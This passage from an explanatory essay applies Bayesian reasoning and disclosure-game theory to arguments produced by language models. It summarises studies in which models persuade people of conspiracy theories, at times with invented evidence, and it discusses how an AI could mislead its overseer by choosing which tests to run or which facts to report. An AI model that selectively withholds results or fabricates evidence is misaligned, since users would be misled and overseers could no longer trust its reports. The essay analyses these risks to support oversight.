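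Ballantyne's objection about amateurs is more serious. A thoughtful amateur knows that an expert who could not fault the argument would have to become less confident, and Ballantyne asks why not having studied the subject should excuse the amateur from doing the same. Fantl answers that the amateur can reasonably presume that an expert would find the flaw. If the amateur learns that an expert has tried and failed, that is new evidence, and the amateur may no longer know that the belief is true.

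This answer seems right, but it makes the amateur's belief depend on what experts think. A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that expert opinion was what justified the belief all along. The review's example is the law of non-contradiction, which holds that no statement is both true and false. The logician Graham Priest rejects it, and an amateur may find his argument flawless. The amateur can keep believing the law because most logicians are unconvinced by Priest. If the amateur didn't know what logicians thought, finding the law obvious would not be enough.

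The reviewer also imagines a novice and an expert who both know something and then meet an argument that neither can fault. The reviewer says that on Fantl's account, the expert may lose her knowledge while the novice, watching her, keeps his. Under probability theory, however, a layperson who sees the statistician in the earlier example fail to find a flaw should also lower their confidence to about 73 percent, because the statistician's failure is strong evidence for anyone who learns of it.

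Miriam McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, agrees with Fantl that people rarely owe open-minded engagement to arguments for claims they know are false, but disagrees about whether they should engage at all. Fantl thinks that discussing such an argument with a closed mind often fails if the person admits their mind is closed, and is manipulative if they hide it. McCormick thinks a person can ask a friend who has fallen for the QAnon conspiracy theory how they came to believe it, without pretending that the theory might be true. Fantl replies that the friend will probably want a point-by-point answer to their evidence, and that few people have the charisma to give one while being honest about their closed mind. This difficulty largely disappears when the arguer is a language model, because the user does not need to win it over.

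The policy also seems to protect false beliefs just as well as true ones. A person who denies global warming can dismiss a climate scientist's argument as misleading, just as Fantl dismisses an argument against vaccines. Fantl replies that his principle covers only people who really know, so the denier is misapplying it. People can misapply any rule of this form. The rule that nobody should fire a loaded gun is still right, even though people are sometimes wrong about whether a gun is loaded.

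That defends the principle, but it does not help the denier notice the mistake. A gun owner can open the gun and look, but the denier's main check would be to take the scientist's argument seriously, which the policy forbids to anyone who thinks they know better. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this "ostrich epistemology". Fantl agrees that someone who heard many historians testify that George Washington was not the first US president should become less confident. But by Fantl's principle, the reviewer says, the person should have changed the channel before the historians spoke.

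### A strong belief and a weak one

Fantl claims to know that widespread vaccination reduces health risks, but not that a particular minimum wage increase would leave unemployment unchanged. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure about vaccination because of the medical consensus, and 60 percent sure, from a few half-remembered articles, that a higher minimum wage in her city would not lead to job losses. She asks a language model to argue against each belief, and she finds both arguments convincing.

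If the model is as persuasive as the arguer with a skill of 2 in the earlier toy model, each success has a likelihood ratio of 1.16. Her confidence should then fall from 99 percent to 98.8 percent about vaccination and from 60 percent to 56 percent about the minimum wage, so she would be nearly right to ignore both arguments.

But suppose she is harder to fool than she thinks, and the true ratio is 3.15. She should then be 97 percent sure about vaccination and only 32 percent sure about the minimum wage. If she ignored both arguments, she would be slightly overconfident about vaccination, but she would favour the less likely answer about the minimum wage. Ignoring arguments is much safer for a strong belief, because the belief can still be probable even if the person holding it has badly misjudged how easily they are fooled.

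Fantl's policy does not cover her belief about the minimum wage, since she does not know that it is true. Alexander's policy does cover it if she is gullible about economics, but following it only means staying at 60 percent, which is a very weak opinion. After resisting the model's argument, she may be tempted to treat the belief as having passed a test, even though she refused to let the argument test it.

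Even the 60 percent may be too high. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that an amateur who cannot judge the arguments against a belief may be equally unable to judge the arguments that led them to it. The articles she half remembers may have convinced her only because she read them first. Ballantyne describes a better-informed person in a related position, who thought carefully about government spending and economic growth fifteen years ago and now finds thousands of newer publications on the subject. The old reasons still seem right, but some of that unread work challenges them. Ballantyne thinks beliefs like this usually stop being rational, while Fantl thinks more of them remain rational.

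Refusing to update preserves whatever a person believed when they began refusing. If Alexander had adopted his policy just after finishing *Ages in Chaos*, he would have stayed a follower of Velikovsky. The policy served him well because he first replaced his own impressions with the views of archaeologists, who would probably have said something different if the evidence had been different. The belief a person keeps needs to come from a source that does not depend on the kind of argument they have decided to distrust.

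Educated opinion can still be wrong. A law student who had researched the history of eugenics in the United States commented under Alexander's essay that virtually everyone involved had convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, Pierce Butler was the only justice who dissented, and he gave no reasons. Someone who deferred to educated opinion at the time would have accepted the policy and kept supporting it even after hearing a good argument against it.

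An overseer checking the work of a more capable AI system is often closer to the minimum-wage case than to the vaccination case. She learns little from failing to find a flaw in the system's explanation, and no community of experts has examined this work. She does have a base rate, meaning how often similar work has turned out to be sound. As in the earlier code-change example, that rate may be too low for her to accept the work without testing it.

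## When the arguer chooses which facts you see

An argument with no flaws and only true facts can still mislead a judge if the arguer leaves things out. Facts chosen because they favour one conclusion are selected evidence, and their weight depends on how the arguer chose them.

### The fact and the choice to mention it

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) returns to the clever arguer hired to sell one of two boxes. This time the buyer can't look at the boxes, and the law forbids the arguer to lie but allows omissions. If the arguer says that box B has a blue stamp, which is a sign of a diamond, then the stamp is there, and it seems the buyer should use Bayes' rule to become more confident that the box holds a diamond. But then an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make the buyer believe anything.

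Yudkowsky's solution is for the buyer to use the likelihood ratio for everything she has observed, which includes this arguer's choice to mention the stamp as well as the stamp itself. His example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads now depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips before looking and would have reported tails too, each head doubles the odds and the probability is 89 percent. If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6 percent. If the speaker wanted the coin to look biased towards heads, and would have named three heads whenever there were at least three, the probability is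 59 percent.

The Monty Hall problem confuses people for the same reason. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. Whether she should switch to the remaining door depends on how the host decides what to open, although she sees the same empty room in every case. If the host always opens a door to an empty room, she should switch. If the host would have opened that door whatever was behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when her first choice was right, she should stay.

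### Five facts from a pool of unknown size

Suppose a user asks a language model to argue that a supplement improves sleep. Each relevant finding independently favours the supplement with probability 0.6 if it works and 0.4 if it doesn't. The model shows the user five favourable findings whenever it has at least five. These invented numbers show how much the user's update should depend on the pool of all findings the model could have chosen from.

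| Findings in the pool | Shows five if the claim is true | Shows five if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 1.0% | 7.6 | 88% |
| 6 | 23% | 4.1% | 5.7 | 85% |
| 10 | 83% | 37% | 2.3 | 69% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 95% | 1.05 | 51% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 1 | 50% |

The user could be reading the same five true findings in every row. Checking them more carefully won't help her, because the rows differ in the findings she did not see.

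She therefore has to estimate the size of the pool, which is easy to do badly. Suppose it is equally likely to have held five findings or a hundred. The correct ratio is then only 1.07, not the 4.3 or so she would get by averaging the ratios for the two pool sizes. An arguer with a hundred findings can nearly always produce five favourable ones, while an arguer with only five rarely can, so seeing five should make her about 96 percent sure that the pool was the large one. Even a modest suspicion that the arguer had many findings to choose from can remove most of the weight of the five she sees.

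With a language model, that suspicion is usually justified. Someone who spends an afternoon in a library might find six relevant results. In that time, a model with a search tool can go through hundreds of documents, and it can also draw on its training. Writing up what it finds takes very little effort. One study can also supply many findings if it reports several outcomes for several age groups over several periods. Real findings also differ in strength, so a model with a hundred can show the five most striking, which will look better than the best five out of ten whether or not the supplement works.

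A large pool of findings is valuable if nobody selects from it. If the model reported all hundred findings and sixty were favourable, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300. Five findings drawn at random, all favourable, would give a ratio of 7.6, whatever the size of the pool. So a user who can trust the model's count learns more by asking how many findings it examined and how many were favourable than by asking for better examples.

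The judge may also learn something when the arguer stops. In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky describes a listener whose confidence rises with each point and drops suddenly at the word "Therefore", because no more points will follow. Suppose there are ten findings and the arguer presents every favourable one. After five, the probability is 69 percent if more might still come. A sixth would raise it to 79 percent. If the arguer stops at five, the other five must be unfavourable, and the probability returns to 50 percent. A commenter called g adds that a run of weak points can lower confidence earlier, because people usually present their best points first. Neither inference works well when a model stops because the user asked for five bullet points.

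Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome evidence. Someone annoyed by a contrary argument probably already knows the subject and the best arguments on their own side. They have no reason to suppose they've missed other facts in their favour, so the contrary argument still counts as evidence. Someone who hears only one side of an unfamiliar question should be much more careful.

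This is good advice about human opponents, but a model's search may go far beyond what either side knew. If the model finds five obscure studies against a view that the user knows well, an equally thorough search for supporting studies would probably find some. The user then has reason to believe there are favourable facts she hasn't seen, but she would have to run the second search to find out, and she can't assume beforehand that the two sides would balance.

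Selected facts can mislead more when the reader infers a connection that the facts don't establish. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave language models social-media feeds of true fragments, arranged to suggest a rumour that no fragment established. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours more than 65 percent of the time. In one case, a model saw a count of 13 people near reports about hostages and concluded that there were 13 hostages. Acceptance stayed above 50 percent when the researchers took a majority vote of five models or had another model review the same evidence. This is discouraging for an overseer who plans to use models as judges. Adding a monitor that checked whether any single post directly supported the claim made the models' decisions 5.6 to 29 percentage points more accurate.

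### When silence gives the arguer away

Under some conditions, a judge can completely correct for the selection. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981. Suppose every seller of a product has a certificate with a quality score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. Sellers can show or hide their certificates but can't forge them, and buyers buy more when they expect higher quality.

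1. Suppose buyers at first treat a silent seller as average, a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing their certificates.
2. The sellers who are still silent have scores of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. Buyers now treat silence as a 2, so sellers with a 3 gain by showing theirs.
3. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 show theirs as well.
4. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain, and buyers treat anyone who is silent as a 1.

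Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981) proves it in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who knows many facts and may be as vague as he likes, as long as he says nothing false. Since he could always reveal everything, he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality. Her estimate is therefore never lower than the full facts would justify. But a rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, for the same reason that the programmer's expected probability after her test had to equal her probability before it. Estimates that are never too low and are right on average can't be too high either, so the salesman has hidden nothing that would change hers.

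This requires that the salesman can't misstate a fact, and that the buyer knows what facts he has and what he wants her to believe. Showing and reading the facts must take no money or effort. The salesman must gain from every improvement in her opinion, and she must assume the worst about anything he leaves out.

A language model can misstate facts, but a user can check the ones that matter most. The more serious problem is that she doesn't know which facts the model has. Milgrom says that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests relaxing this assumption by making the number of facts uncertain, but doesn't pursue the idea. In the certificate example, suppose half of all sellers never had their product tested and can't prove that they didn't. A seller who shows no certificate might now have nothing to hide, so buyers will value the product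 at about 2.6. Sellers with a 3 or more still show their certificates, but those with a 1 or a 2 can stay silent and pass as untested indefinitely. Likewise, a model that mentions no unfavourable study may have found none, or may not have looked.

Having more facts to choose from makes this worse. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a firm that could report so many measures of its performance that the market is never certain it has seen everything relevant, however much the firm discloses. Someone reading a long, detailed answer from a model can't be certain of that either. A record of the model's searches and tests helps an overseer, because she can see whether it ran a test and didn't mention the result.

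The reader's attention is also limited. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that each fact the salesman left out is no better than the weakest one he showed. A user can apply this rule when she knows roughly how many facts there are. If there are thirty studies of a supplement, and the weakest of the five that a system cites in its favour is poor, she can assume that the other twenty-five are no better.

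Whether the judge knows the arguer's goal depends on who instructed the arguer. A user who asked for a case in favour of the supplement knows it. Someone talking to a shop's chatbot may be able to guess it, but a company can also give a model instructions that its users never see.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that unravelling can also fail when the judge has only a few options. Suppose buyers no longer choose how much to buy, but buy one unit if they expect a quality of at least 3. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average quality, which is 3, and every seller makes a sale. A seller whose quality is 5 has no reason to disclose it, so buyers can't tell from silence that a seller's quality is 1. An overseer who only accepts or rejects work may be in the same position, because a system that has done excellent work gains nothing by distinguishing it from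 work that barely passes. She could avoid this by announcing that she will reject any work submitted without its test results.

Even in simple settings, people are often not sceptical enough when someone withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had pairs of people play a disclosure game in which a sender could reveal information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the missing information unless they received repeated feedback. Users of a model rarely get such feedback, because they seldom learn what the model left out.

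A warning can give readers some of the suspicion they lack. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that language models may present information selectively and emphasize one side. A more specific version also named the answer the model was instructed to promote. This tells the reader the arguer's goal, which she needs to know for unravelling, but she still doesn't know how many facts the model had to choose from.

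### The prosecutor's investigation

An arguer who has to report every result can still choose which questions to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor and the judge at first both believe that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, and the judge sees those choices and the full results.

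The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and she convicts 30 percent of the time if the investigation reveals the whole truth. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which raises the probability of guilt from 30 percent to 50. At 50 percent the judge is indifferent and, by assumption, convicts, so she convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent.

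Nobody has deceived her, and she has applied Bayes' rule correctly. Her probability of guilt is 50 percent in 60 cases and zero in the other 40, which averages to the 30 percent she started with. The prosecutor gains because she makes a yes-or-no decision. A conviction when she is 50 percent sure helps him as much as one when she is 99 percent sure, so he gives up the extra certainty to get more convictions. Her decisions are right 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

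A model that chooses the tests for its own code is in the same position as this prosecutor. Suppose 30 percent of its changes are sound, and its overseer accepts any change that is at least as likely to be sound as faulty. If every sound change and three sevenths of the faulty ones pass the tests, she will accept 60 percent of the changes, and half of those will be faulty, even though the model reports every result honestly. If she instead accepts only changes that are at least 90 percent likely to be sound, the most permissive tests that will satisfy her let through about 5 percent of the faulty changes, and her decisions will be right about 97 percent of the time. This works only if she keeps to the higher standard even when she is tempted to accept a change that is 60 percent likely to be sound.

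All of this depends on the prosecutor being unable to hide a result. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and they will volunteer the evidence that helps their own case. Kamenica and Gentzkow give clinical trials as another example, because major medical journals consider only trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone.

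Suppose instead that the prosecutor could repeat the test up to five times, independently, and report only an incriminating result. He would get one for every guilty defendant and for 94 percent of the innocent ones. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06 and the probability of guilt rises only to 31 percent, so a judge who knows that the prosecutor can hide results never convicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that an arguer facing a rational judge does at least as well when bound to report every result as under any other form of communication. But if the judge takes each report at face value, the prosecutor who can hide results convicts about 96 percent of defendants, so an arguer has reason to accept a disclosure rule only if its audience would otherwise be suspicious.

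If the judge can see what the arguer investigated, the rule doesn't have to force the arguer to reveal its results. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, describes a version in which the arguer publicly chooses what to find out, learns the result in private, and then decides how much of it to reveal in verifiable form. The outcomes are the same as with full commitment. Because the judge knows a result exists, she can treat silence as bad news, much as buyers do when they know that every seller has a certificate. For an overseer, a tamper-proof list of the tests a model ran may therefore be nearly as useful as a promise to report all the results.

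Without a public investigation or a binding rule, theory predicts less. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies disclosure without commitment and finds that any payoffs the arguer could achieve by designing the information in advance can also arise, at least approximately, in some equilibrium. So full disclosure is only one of many possibilities, and the judge can't assume she is in the equilibrium that suits her.

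Many arguers follow a fixed reporting rule only some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank that sometimes issues its official report and sometimes issues whatever message a political leader chooses, while the firm reading it can't tell which. In one example, the official report is favourable three quarters of the time when conditions are good and one quarter of the time when they are bad, so a favourable report is three times as likely in good conditions as in bad. If the leader keeps that official rule but has an even chance of replacing the report with a favourable one, a favourable report is only 1.4 times as likely in good conditions. Good news from a model that follows an instruction to report failed tests only half the time should be discounted in a similar way.

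### Adding up many arguments

Because a model can supply fifty arguments as easily as one, a judge also needs a way to combine them. In *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments* (2023), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discusses Ronny Fernandez's claim that people tend to judge a position by the average quality of the arguments for it, rather than by adding them up or going by the best one. Fifty acceptable arguments would then be less persuasive than a single excellent one. Kokotajlo had noticed this when explaining why he expected advanced AI soon. He would list his reasons from strongest to weakest, and when he reached a dubious one, people attacked it and sometimes rejected the whole set.

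The evidence for this is mostly personal experience. A commenter suggested that people may respond to the weakest point because they have the most to say about it. AI systems also persuade partly by making many factual claims, which doesn't fit averaging very well. Bayes' rule supports adding when arguments are independent and nobody selected them. Their likelihood ratios multiply, so three arguments with a ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, and a weak argument on the same side does no harm. But if all three rest on the same clinical trial, the combined ratio may be little more than 3. Another commenter recommends breaking arguments down into the evidence behind them and removing any overlap before adding them up.

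Fernandez defends averaging as a reasonable shortcut in some situations. A person who offers a terrible argument has shown poor judgment, so their best argument is more likely to have a hidden flaw. They may also be willing to use bad reasoning to win. And if people present their best points first, a weak fourth point suggests that they have run out of good ones.

These reasons mostly don't apply to a language model that someone has asked for ten arguments. It will usually write ten whether or not there are ten good ones, so a poor tenth argument shows mainly that the user asked for too many. Averaging the strength of the arguments would count that poor one against the model even though it only did what the user asked. Judging by the strongest argument is too lenient, because the strongest of fifty attempts will look impressive even for a false claim, and simply adding the arguments up favors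 longer lists. The most defensible method, though slower, is to reduce the list to separate facts and inferences, count each one once, and compare what remains with the result of an equally thorough search for the other side.

### Who supplies the arguments

The philosopher Robin McKenna applies a similar concern to public debate in *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025). The paper describes a "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. Nobody can think of all the arguments alone, so people depend on universities, newspapers, think tanks and one another to supply them. Ideally, this stock is a representative sample, with the central arguments on every side and weaker ones in proportion.

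McKenna worries that a few companies could come to dominate this market. People need a lot of time to construct and spread arguments, whereas a model can produce huge numbers of them in minutes, and very few organisations can afford to build the leading models. Those companies could decide which arguments are plentiful and which are scarce, even if they had good intentions, nobody lied, and their models were no more persuasive than people.

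Selection can also distort public debate. A citizen who meets twenty arguments for a policy and two against it may reasonably take the imbalance as evidence for the policy when many people with different interests have looked for arguments on both sides. If one model wrote eighteen of the twenty, a single process selected those eighteen, and she should count them as closer to one source than to eighteen.

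McKenna is less worried about the rationality of the individual reader. Imagine a chatbot built to give good arguments for cutting taxes, especially on the very rich. McKenna finds nothing irrational in a user who considers these arguments and becomes substantially less confident that taxes on the rich should rise, because the user is responding to new evidence. It seems right that the user should become less confident, but not substantially less. The chatbot would have found good arguments for lower taxes almost regardless of the facts, so they justify only a small change unless they are better than the user should have expected from it.

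AI companies can also shape debate by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the researchers behind that experiment, who warn that this could tilt political contests even if everyone had equal access to the models. They also say cheap persuasion could help public defenders, small charities and people representing themselves in court compete with richer opponents. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many independent companies supply models and how much their refusals overlap.

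High volume doesn't always favour one conclusion either. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* describes accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI to write polarising posts on both sides of the political spectrum. A reader who counted arguments would have found plenty on each side and learned nothing from the balance, because the operation had also chosen how much to post for each.

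When a user compares a model's best case for each side, she has to allow for its developer's policy. One side's case may seem weak only because the developer discouraged the model from making it. Asking another company's model can help her tell whether this is the reason, unless both companies have the same policy.

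## Whether true claims persuade people more than false ones

The toy model assumed that an arguer is more persuasive when its claim is true, but only experiments can show how large this truth advantage is. Researchers can estimate it by having the same AI system argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others, then comparing how much each group's beliefs shift toward the claim they heard.

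### Conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in too many other ways. Participants then exchanged messages with a language model, typically sending four or five, and rated the theory again. The researchers had told the model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the four studies they allowed it to invent evidence. Their fact-checking system classed 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, so a model that argued against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

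In the first study, with 1,092 participants, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. In the second study, with 814 participants, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either study, and the confidence intervals make it unlikely that true claims had an advantage of more than four points in either.

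Participants in the first study started at about 55. A rise of 13.6 points from there is the right response to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. But the model moved people about as far when it argued for the false side, so being moved by a typical amount was evidence with a likelihood ratio close to 1. A participant with no other way to judge the model's case should have returned to roughly her starting point.

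Very large shifts were more informative. In the first study, 16 percent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Someone who began at 50 and ended above 90 should therefore have moved only to about 70. Most people shifted by less than 40 points, and shifts of that size have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9.

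The researchers found this difference only when they looked at the full distribution afterwards, though the later studies showed the same pattern. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points and someone who starts below 40 can't fall by 40. Since the average starting point was 55, probably more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise. The true side was also almost always the sceptical one, so the experiments can't show whether truth made the difference or whether people find it easier to drop a strange theory than to adopt one fully.

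Participants' ratings of the arguments were no better a guide to the truth. In the first study, they gave the case for the conspiracy an average strength of 4.11 out of 5 and the case against it 3.84. They also rated the case for it as more informative about things they had not heard before (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10), and thought the two were about equally biased. The second study gave similar results, but when Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies and kept only the conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, the ratings slightly favoured the case against. A plausible explanation for the higher ratings for the conspiracy in the first two studies is that most people already know the official account of the moon landing, so a case for the conspiracy contains more surprises, and it also agrees with a suspicion the participant has just described.

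### Telling the model to be truthful

In the third study, with 818 participants, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The case against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but the case for them raised it by only 4.6. If individual shifts were normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 22 points, as the reported confidence intervals imply, half of the people who heard the true side would have moved by at least 11 points, compared with about 38 percent of those who heard the false side. The likelihood ratio for a shift that large would be about 1.3.

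Part of the change came from the conversations, about 15 percent of those where the model was told to promote a theory, in which it didn't try to. It often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64 percent of the standard model's.

The instruction reduced the share of plainly false claims in the case for the theories from 23 to 6 percent, so most of the remaining persuasion must have come from claims that were at least roughly accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the case for a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third, because it used evidence selected to support the theory.

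The fourth study had 1,272 participants and used four models that were close to the frontier in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in a theory by 23.2 points when promoting it and lowered belief by 17.1 points when arguing against it. Grok 4 raised belief by 20.9 points and lowered it by 18.5. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive when arguing for the true side, lowering belief by 25.3 points but raising it by only 16.1. All three made many false claims when promoting a theory, from 41 percent of the relevant claims for Claude to 89 percent for Gemini.

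GPT-5.2 attempted to promote the theory in only 21 percent of conversations. More often it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. If it almost always agreed to argue against a theory when assigned to, as GPT-4o had, then it was more than four times as likely to argue for its assigned side when that side was true as when it was false. A user would have learned more from its agreeing to make a case than from how convincing the case was. The model's willingness to argue is informative only for falsehoods that it recognizes and that its developer has trained it not to promote. It would not help a user judge a novel claim about a particular piece of code.

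The fourth study also asked participants to write a social-media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points and raised the proportion who would share one opposing it by 22 points. Hearing the case for a theory had much smaller effects. When Costello and colleagues counted only the conversations in which the model followed instructions, arguments for the true side changed posts about three times as much as arguments for the false side, although the two changed private beliefs almost equally. Perhaps people apply a stricter standard when they risk looking foolish in public. Nobody published these posts, so real behaviour could differ.

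After each conversation that promoted a theory, the researchers disclosed that the AI might have used false information, and a second model rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first study and 15.4 in the second, to slightly below its level before the conversation. So the false beliefs were easy to correct, at least within minutes. But the second model always argued for the truth, and participants had just been warned about the first. Nobody tested whether a dishonest "correction" would undo a true case equally well, though Karpathy's experience with his blog post suggests it might.

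### A quiz with right answers

Researchers can use a quiz to separate truth from direction, because they can assign a persuader either answer to the same question. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten two-choice questions each, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people worked alone, and the rest chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

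Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, but its lead was larger for the wrong answer. In a follow-up, the researchers compared another model, DeepSeek v3, with the earlier human persuaders on the trivia and illusion questions. The table shows how often quiz takers ended up choosing the persuader's answer.

| Persuader | When its answer was right | When its answer was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
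|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all questions | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Human, all questions | 85.1% | 35.4% | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek v3, trivia and illusions | 91.9% | 34.7% | 2.6 |
| Human, trivia and illusions | 89.8% | 28.2% | 3.2 |

These ratios are well above 1, and higher than the ratio of about 1.2 that Jones and colleagues' results imply for GPT-5. But they don't reflect the argument alone, because many quiz takers would have chosen the same answer without hearing it. People who worked alone were right 70.2 percent of the time. Their answers would therefore have matched a silent persuader's 70.2 percent of the time when it was right and 29.8 percent of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 2.4. Agreement with Claude was weaker evidence of the right answer than a quiz taker's own unaided choice would have been.

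The paper also reports accuracy, though these figures don't quite match those for compliance. Claude raised accuracy from 70.2 to 82.4 percent when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55.1 percent when it argued for wrong ones. So it corrected about 12 answers in every 100 in the first case and turned about 15 in every 100 from right to wrong in the second. If it never pushed anyone away from the answer it was defending, a quiz taker it persuaded to switch had about a 55 percent chance of having been right at first.

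That is compatible with a likelihood ratio above 1. Claude corrected about 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong and made wrong about 22 percent of those that would have been right, so being persuaded had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in favour of Claude's answer. But the odds in favour of the quiz taker's first choice started at more than 2 to 1, and a ratio of 1.9 isn't quite enough to overcome that. She should have become much less sure of her first answer without switching.

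Human persuaders corrected and spoiled answers at the same rate, about 8 in every 100. Averaged over both sides, quiz takers were right about 70 percent of the time after talking to a human and about 69 percent after talking to Claude, so an arguer assigned a side by coin toss left people no better informed than if they had worked alone. Some of what they heard was useful and could in principle have improved their results, but they could not distinguish it well enough from the rest.

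Quiz takers became somewhat harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its right answers did not fall significantly. If the decline was steady, people were about 1.7 times as likely to end up on Claude's side when it was right as when it was wrong on the first question, and 2.3 times as likely on the tenth. People who stayed at least 80 percent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it were also less compliant on later questions (60.5 percent, down from 72.6). They seem to have caught the model being wrong about something they knew and trusted it less afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, and ten questions is a short time to learn how reliable a partner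 is.

### More claims, accurate or not

A false case sometimes works as well as a true one, and the best evidence on why comes from studies of claim density, the number of checkable factual claims an arguer makes in a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and used both AI and professional fact-checkers to examine 466,769 claims.

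Instructing models to supply facts and evidence persuaded people more than any of the other seven strategies tested, which included storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the person's views and background added less than half a point on average. Differences in claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75 percent among models with commercial developers' own training.

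Changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate, though about 81 percent of all claims were accurate. When instructed to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. This version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and about 13 percentage points less accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

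The errors may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims had an additional effect. A likely explanation is that a model producing many claims quickly runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones. If so, the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate, with no significant change in persuasiveness.

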